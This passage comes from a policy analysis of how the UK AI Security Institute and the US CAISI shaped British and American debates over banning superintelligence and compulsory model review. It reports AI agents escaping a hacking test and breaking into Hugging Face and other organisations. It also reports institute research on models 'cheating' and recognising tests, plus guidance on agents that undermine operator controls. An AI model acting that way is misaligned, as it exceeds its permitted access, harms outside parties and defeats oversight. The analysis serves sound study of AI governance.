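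The Mint column also says that the institute's staff came from technology companies, universities and AI safety organisations, and that many took a pay cut to join. They have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, but in private they voice worries, and many want the government to intervene more. This is some evidence that the institute takes people away from the campaign, since a number of its staff would make very credible campaigners. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew wide public attention to superintelligence by speaking openly about his fears. An institute researcher cannot easily do that, though she can talk to ministers. The evidence for what staff think comes from one columnist.

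The institute has had good access to models, but that access is not guaranteed. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. By September, according to the legal site Mondaq, Anthropic had decided not to submit the next version, Mythos 5.1, to the institute before release.

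### How parliamentarians used the findings

The AI Security Institute published its first overall assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report brought together two years of tests, covering more than 30 models according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both sides could draw on its findings. The institute's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models, but several hours, about 40 times as long, for the next. They could still get around the protections of every system they tested. DIGIT, a technology news site, noted that the institute did not intend the report to make policy recommendations.

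Lord Hunt of Kings Heath is a Labour peer who served as a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer. In February 2026, as governments met for an AI summit in New Delhi, he called in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* for Britain to lead an international effort to stop work on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could proceed safely and the public supported it. He quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

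Hunt also cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. He noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in, but he saw no sign that the companies would arrange this themselves. He thought military powers had their own reason to agree, because an arms race could make them lose control of their own weapons. He also pointed out that nations had reached a nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War, and that 98% of all nations had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

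The sentence Hunt took from the institute describes something that might happen, not a test, and campaigners had been giving the same warning for years. Using it gave him the authority of an official body, but he did not need the jailbreaks or anything else the testers had measured. This supports the idea that institutes lend campaigners credibility. It is weaker evidence that the institutes' experiments change minds, and nothing in Hunt's article suggests that he supported a moratorium because of the report.

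He also cited the institute as one of Britain's qualifications for leading the negotiations, along with the country's early rules on in vitro fertilisation and its part in past arms treaties. A parliamentarian writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had done the same in December 2025, before the report came out. The parliamentarian wanted Parliament to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and thought the institute was well placed to enforce the law. The institute's existence was at least as useful to both arguments as its results were.

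Other campaigners in Parliament often drew on different sources. On 10 December 2025, eight days before the institute's report, an MP opened a Commons debate on AI safety by thanking two members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, he based his question on MI5's warning, although the institute had published its report just three weeks earlier. He called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

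Baroness Harding offered the Lords an argument that does not depend on test results. A speaker in a debate on 29 January recalled her example of the committee led by Mary Warnock, which proposed a ban on experimenting on human embryos after 14 days when scientists could not yet keep them alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On this view, Parliament should decide what to prohibit before anyone can do it. An institute that tests finished models would always report too late to inform that decision.

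The institute's later work is closer to what campaigners fear. It has published research on what it calls cheating, when a model does something outside its task or against its stated rules. Mondaq (2026) mentions this research as background to the bill, including the finding that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. That would also make the institute's own job harder. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system, and that evaluation becomes less reliable as models learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them. If Rost is right, the institute could report fewer alarming results just as models became more dangerous. Its influence on Parliament would then depend on ministers and MPs believing warnings that its tests could no longer fully support.

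### What the bill would ban

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the bill. It said in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which was online by 22 May, that it had worked with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and that supporters in Parliament would soon introduce the draft. ControlAI republished the text the day before Sobel presented it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

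Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with human abilities, but ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines it by the threat to British security. The definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage that security because it can overpower, evade or sideline the authorities (the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police). An AI that could disable all four would count even if it was poor at most other things. The definition would exclude a system that was better than people at nearly everything but posed no such threat, though ControlAI would probably doubt that anyone could build one.

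Most of the bill deals with what it calls precursors, things that bring superintelligence closer, because a ban on the finished system would come too late to be much use. The home secretary would have to list certain precursors and could add others.

| Precursor | What the home secretary would have to list | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and report on large users |
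| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without real human direction | Developers take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Anyone who deliberately pursues it commits an offence |

The bill would make it a crime to work on superintelligence deliberately or to recklessly disregard the risk of creating it. Deliberately making an AI markedly better at one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A developer charged with deliberate work could not use compliance with a voluntary code as a defence, so a company's scaling policy would not protect it.

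The bill would also let the home secretary suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. It would give her a power that Britain now lacks, to order a developer to stop for up to six months once a listed skill reached a dangerous level, even if the developer had done nothing illegal. She could renew the order after giving Parliament her reasons.

The bill does not mention the institute, but the powers it grants would be hard to use without people who can do the institute's work. Someone with expertise in evaluating AI would have to judge whether an improvement in a skill is large enough to matter. Inspectors could demand access to a system and test it. They could also stop the developer from watching the test or keeping the results, presumably so that it could not train the next model to pass. The institute, by contrast, currently shares its findings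 with the developer.

The home secretary could appoint a public authority to enforce the law, and the AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice. That would be controversial, since the Tony Blair Institute advised against giving it such a role in 2024. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI helped develop that advice, as did academics. They may have been right about the AI Security Institute's independence, but the companies also had an interest in being tested by a body that could not give them orders.

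Some of the work would have little to do with testing models. Somebody would have to keep a register of large suppliers of computing power, check their reports and search premises.

The ban would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. Research by Google DeepMind's staff in London could fall within it even if they trained the model abroad, but most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States would not. The bill therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. Ministers would have to hold at least one international meeting in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually on their efforts and progress, but they could not be punished for failing to get a treaty.

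### The letter and the refusal

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, describes a broad group that included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, John McDonnell on the Labour left and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The signatories wanted Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter.

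The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. This made it very unlikely to pass, because a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* made this point when Sobel introduced the bill, and Mondaq expected it to make little further progress. Its second reading, when MPs debate the principle of a bill, was due on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether they debated it that day. MPs run out of time to debate many bills of this kind, so the lack of a debate would be little evidence of how many MPs supported a ban.

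Ministers also refused a smaller measure. Before the summer, Sobel had worked with ControlAI to amend a cybersecurity bill so that the government could shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than 10 MPs. After members of the House of Lords proposed similar powers, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing a system.

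### Did ministers use the institute as an excuse?

If the institute crowded out a ban, we would expect ministers to have cited it when they refused to legislate. They did mention it often. In February 2026 Baroness Berger asked in the Lords when superintelligence might arrive and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that the institute helped to assess serious risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a written question on whether the government's modelling of AI risks was adequate, and his answer began with the institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both questions were about understanding risks, which is the institute's job, so it was reasonable to mention it.

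An exchange in the Lords on 16 July is more telling because it concerned legislation. The minister replied that the government was preparing a bill on regulation for growth. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister added that "through our world-leading AI Security Institute" the government was supporting international safeguards and keeping up with what models could do. The government pointed to the institute again in September, after the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for a treaty to regulate the development of superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as responding that Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally".

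In both cases someone asked about binding rules and the government talked about its institute. We would expect this if the institute made it easier to refuse such rules. But in neither reply did the government claim that Britain can do without a law or a treaty because it has an institute, and no minister said so outright in any of these exchanges. Narayan came closest in his evidence to MPs in July, when he mentioned the institute's access to models while discussing possible legislation.

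Ministers usually gave other reasons for not legislating. In December 2025 the science and technology department told campaigners that existing regulators already covered AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

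*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on material without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, but this is different from a law against training. Developers can also buy licences or train abroad. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an AI model because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If Narayan was right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose very little from a ban, and the main effect would be to commit the government to seeking a treaty.

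Ministers also had arguments from existing regulation, copyright, infrastructure and the futility of acting alone, so they would probably have refused the bill even without the institute. The institute may have made the refusals sound more responsible, but there is little sign that it caused them.

A slower effect, in which the institute eased the pressure to regulate, is harder to rule out. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025 it had not published a bill, which the LabourList article attributed to competing priorities. Without an institute, the government might have felt more pressure to keep its promise. But it might also have known too little about the models to write a sensible law, or have dropped the promise anyway because it wanted growth and good relations with Washington.

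Recent events are evidence against a strong crowding-out effect. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the government would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had already called for a new AI bill. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 also helped critics, because ministers cannot easily rely on voluntary access that a company can withdraw. But the same Chatham House article notes that Britain was missing from a statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for controls on the most advanced models. Britain's government was therefore not the most ambitious, even among countries of similar influence, despite having the best-funded institute.

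### The campaign, the report and the break-in

The incidents of summer 2026 may also explain Parliament's interest. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, which had left the models with internet access.

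An institute's report describes what an AI might do under certain conditions, but in this case agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. The incident quickly got legislators' attention. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asked the government what the break-in meant for Britain's safety arrangements and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Late in July, Sobel wrote of "an early warning shot" and urged ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority.

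But the campaign began before the incident. City AM reported in December 2025, before the institute published its report and seven months before the break-in, that more than 100 parliamentarians were already backing ControlAI's call for binding regulation. Goldsmith was one of the leading supporters then, so his signature on the September 2026 letter does not show that anything had changed his mind.

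| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | More than 100 parliamentarians back binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| 18 December 2025 | The institute publishes its trends report |
| February 2026 | Hunt cites the report in calling for a moratorium |
| April 2026 | The institute publishes its findings on Mythos |
| By 22 May 2026 | ControlAI puts its draft bill online |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
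| Late July 2026 | Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's call |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces the bill |
| 11 September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister to support it |

On these figures, about 25 parliamentarians joined between early December and late July. Even if the institute's report and the break-in persuaded all of them, the other four-fifths of the supporters had joined before either event. The campaign had also written its bill before the summer. ControlAI deserves most of the credit for building this group, since it recruited the parliamentarians and gave them a bill to introduce.

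But the figures measure slightly different things. The earlier supporters had asked for binding regulation, while the 70 who signed in September asked for a ban. The break-in may have persuaded some people who wanted regulation to support a ban. It is also possible that ControlAI first asked for a ban in September, and that many of the 70 would have signed earlier if asked. A count of those who supported a ban in June would help to decide between these explanations, but ControlAI didn't publish one. Coxon's resignation came at about the same time as the bill, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the break-in.

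Jonathan Berry was the AI minister when Sunak founded the institute. By December 2025 he was calling for binding global rules with "tripwires" for the most powerful models, as well as tests and off switches. That sequence would be consistent with a stepping-stone effect if he learned from the institute, but he may have already held these views in government and been unable to express them. He is also only one person, and he was asking for conditions on development rather than a ban.

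Concern within the government had been growing before the break-in. On 6 July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for international rules and warned against waiting for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). The intelligence agencies of five countries had recently warned that AI-driven attacks capable of overwhelming their defences were only months away, and Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos. The institute's testing of Mythos may have contributed to the government's concern, but so did Anthropic's decision.

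Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had suggested in March that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. The break-in was a mild test of this. Parliament asked more questions and former ministers backed the bill, but the government still refused to support it. Either the crisis was too small, or ministers need something besides a crisis before they will consider a ban.

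### The prime minister's warning

The institute's clearest influence on politics came on 30 November, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on the letter from the institute's directors. They believed that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

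Burnham then had the letter published, though governments often keep unwelcome advice private. He presented the institute's warning to Parliament as a reason to act. In December 2025, by contrast, the UK government had welcomed the trends report as "evidence, not speculation" and as a way to unlock the benefits of AI. The new warning had more effect on what the prime minister said, even though it was less certain than a test result.

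The letter explains only part of what Burnham did. Weeks earlier, he had promised at his party's conference to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline the week before. The government believed the attackers had used AI tools. He told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. This suggests that incidents made him want to speak about AI, and that the institute gave him an authoritative account of where it might lead.

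The directors were especially worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement, which they thought had come much closer in recent months. Sobel's bill would have made deliberate work on automated AI research a criminal offence. The institute and the campaigners had therefore identified the same danger, but the government proposed a much milder response. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asks for international agreement that humans must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and intervene. He also wants developers to report risks and incidents, independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI to serve the public, but he does not propose to stop anyone from automating AI research.

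These proposals closely match what an institute can do. Britain's institute will publish draft international standards for discussion, and Burnham has offered its expertise to companies and other governments. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he hopes to get a "Manchester Compact" signed at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027, nearly a year after he called the matter urgent. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to begin. A campaigner might see this as evidence that a government with a testing institute tends to propose more testing. But the proposals go well beyond what Britain was offering in September, and almost any agreement to halt development would include independent checks.

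In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House in December, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead work towards global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. The institute can help draft those guardrails and advise on how to check them, but it has much less influence over whether the US government wants them. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

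## The American institute under two administrations

Britain's institute has kept its funding and its access to the prime minister through changes of government. No act of Congress established the American institute, so a president can, on his own authority, rename it, redirect it or stop it from publishing, and Donald Trump's administration has done all three. Some people who joined the institute under Joe Biden had worried about an AI catastrophe for years, and what became of their efforts is relevant to anyone considering putting effort into a similar body.

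### Three names

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 after an executive order from Biden. The order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the institute's partnerships with more than 200 universities, companies and allies to develop benchmarks and good practice.

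According to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer.

Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, in charge of testing models for national security risks (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). He saw voluntary tests as a step towards regulation, but his work at the institute would depend on who won the next election.

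Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would be industry's main point of contact in the government and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI and oppose foreign regulation of American technology. A week earlier, Lutnick had said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

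Observers disagreed about how much had changed. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's main role looked more or less the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. But Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, wrote that the institute, which had once worked with universities and civil society on the science of safety, would now mainly serve industry. She added that the narrowing had begun under Biden, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

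Both sides could be right, since the same staff could run the same tests for a different purpose. For people who fear extinction, the word "demonstrable" was probably the most important change. Unlike a model's ability to find flaws in software, a permanent loss of human control can't be demonstrated before it happens.

The second renaming came in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost word for word the mandate that SSTI listed in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The new name could still cause trouble for campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, because their government now uses almost the same word for the AI that people already have on their phones.

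| Name | From | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Advance the science of AI safety with industry, universities and civil society; test models under voluntary agreements |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Act as industry's main contact; test for "demonstrable risks"; assess foreign AI; oppose foreign regulation |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |

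### The order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, officials began to argue about who should test the most powerful models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Defense One (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House had proposed an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community and that Commerce officials were resisting the proposal.

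The centre was losing influence in other ways too. In April the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In May, White House officials had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

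Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These are organisations, such as infrastructure companies, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order provides for no further check before public release.

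Developers can also refuse. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI. The agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST, but the order does not mention the centre.

The Congressional Research Service noted that a dangerous model could go undetected if its developer declined to take part, if the NSA defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It suggested that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

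The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

The government had more power than the order suggests, because the executive could take a frontier model out of use without a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In August, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if they thought a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. A campaigner for a pause might find this power encouraging, but the same officials could restore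 the model, also without disclosing their reasons.

### The centre in November 2026

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The centre continued testing models for the government.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of 8 November, said that the director who took over after April had resigned within a few months and that the head of NIST was filling in. Other staff had also left. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not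 answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

AP writes that the centre has stopped publishing its research, but the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the reported halt. In October the centre also issued guidance on what developers should do when an AI agent gets out of control during training or testing.

The centre wrote this guidance with the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov describes ten voluntary practices, including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance covers agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. People who want a pause fear this behaviour on a larger scale, so the narrower mandate evidently left some room for work on it.

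The other product was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that it has 600 questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

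These results are unflattering to the industry. But Scale, which hopes to build more tests for officials, published them, not the government. The partnership also dates from February 2025, before the first renaming, so the benchmark is better evidence of the centre's earlier plans than of what it could start in 2026.

### Was the centre captured?

By November the administration controlled the centre. Officials had removed a director, had an announcement taken down and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. It is less clear whether they used that control to hide bad news. The assessment that appeared after the halt was of a Chinese model, which is partly consistent with their having done so. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican, praised similar work on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

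A more innocent explanation is that anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre could assess it without revealing anything a company had shared in confidence. No one has shown that officials altered or suppressed an American assessment because of its findings, although this would be hard for an outsider to show.

The motives the Journal reports also make this an unusual kind of capture. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for officials to give security more weight when evaluating models, while David Sacks, the venture capitalist advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. The officials who silenced the centre were therefore on the stricter side of the argument. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more money and responsibility. It may have valued the centre's skill, but it also had reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to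 security officials who might delay its releases.

So critics were right that the centre lacked independence, though the evidence does not show that this made the government go easier on AI companies. The loss was mostly of public evidence, because the centre, as a civilian agency, could tell legislators and researchers what it had found, and the NSA is unlikely to do that. The American government might now know more about dangerous models while Congress and voters know less. In Britain, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, who had their letter published. The American centre had no permanent director to sign such a letter, and the White House had forced out one director in April within days of his appointment.

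Others told AP that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the British institute has gained from having its chief technology officer advise the prime minister. But the British institute got a large budget as well as access, while by November the American one had only been asked to report. Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that such appointments treat AI safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. If he is right, the centre could gain influence inside the government while saying nothing publicly.

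### Skills for a later law

Someone who had helped build the institute could answer that the centre did its job by surviving, since publicity was never the main point. Few people know how to test advanced AI, and a government that loses its testers cannot quickly replace them when a law requires them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to build on it with a draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. The bill would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents. Officials writing a reporting rule could start from the October guidance, which already suggests when a developer should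 notify the government.

A stronger centre might also come at the expense of state laws. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours. The only American laws aimed at catastrophic risk from AI so far are state laws. If Congress suspended laws like these in exchange for a well-funded testing centre, the centre would have helped to crowd out stronger measures, even if its staff had never wanted that. Congress could avoid this trade by funding the centre and leaving state laws in place.

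It is uncertain how much of the centre's skill remains. The Journal quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying in June that the centre could do sophisticated testing, but people have left since. The best evidence that some skill remains is the guidance, which draws on the centre's own experience of testing frontier models securely. The staff could clearly still do useful work in October. But ten million dollars a year does not pay for many of them, and those who leave for an AI company take their knowledge to the businesses that a later law would regulate.

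### Did weakness create demand for compulsory review?

The most hopeful reading for campaigners is that a weak institute's public failures show the need for a stronger law. The American AI Security Act is a good test of this. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York.

As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations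 before deploying the model.

The centre's decline does not appear to have produced this bill. Gottheimer asked for compulsory review before the decline became visible, and he did not give it as a reason. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued by his office on the day of the order, he complained that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" and said that developers must share dangerous models with the government. The press did not report the halt to publications until the following week. He may have known about the sacking in April, but his statement was about the order.

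In September Gottheimer spoke of "warning signs flashing red". On 17 November he argued that voluntary tests cannot replace national security oversight, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. Neither argument depends on the state of the centre. The second even counts against using the centre, because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The bill has the Commerce Department write the rules, perhaps with the centre's help, but gives the reviews to the NSA. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, which may be why he thought of that agency first.

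Other legislators mostly talked about the break-in at Hugging Face. Representative Ted Lieu cited it in July when he proposed a bill requiring kill switches, according to his office. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members called self-reporting by companies insufficient and pointed to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (ExecutiveGov, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). When 26 members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November, they also gave the summer's break-ins as a reason (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

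The break-in does not explain everything either. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test frontier models before deployment. He must have had it drafted before he knew who was behind the attack. Index.vn had already reported in May, when people were worried about Mythos, that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the centre to lead in developing mandatory requirements, with a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

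The centre's decline created some demand, but mainly for the centre itself. Senator Budd wrote about it in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. They wanted the old arrangement back, or a better-funded version of it, which falls well short of compulsory review.

In a looser sense, the centre's weakness did help. Gottheimer's case relies on companies being able to refuse the government's tests, and it would be harder to make if the centre could compel them. But a well-funded institute without powers of compulsion can draw the same complaint, as the British one has from a Commons committee, so campaigners have no reason here to want an institute to be poor or badly run. Legislators might also have had stronger evidence for compulsory review if the centre had been able to publish what it found over the summer.

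### Compulsory review is not a pause

Gottheimer told voters that his bill "isn't about stopping AI" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He presented it as a way to deploy AI safely and win the race, and the bill's details support that description.

| | Order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
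| Dangers covered | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Whatever the agreed tests cover, including loss of control |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Until the developer shows that it has dealt with the risk |
| What has to wait | Release to trusted partners | Release, or deployment after a major change | Further development |

A developer could keep training a stronger model while the NSA examined the last one. The review also might not have prevented the incident that alarmed Congress, because it would begin only when a company wanted to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the models they used was an unreleased prototype.

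The bill also allows deployment if the government misses its deadline, so a dangerous model could be released legally if the NSA had too few people to finish in time. The skills that the centre has preserved could help prevent this, provided that the NSA used the centre's staff or hired them.

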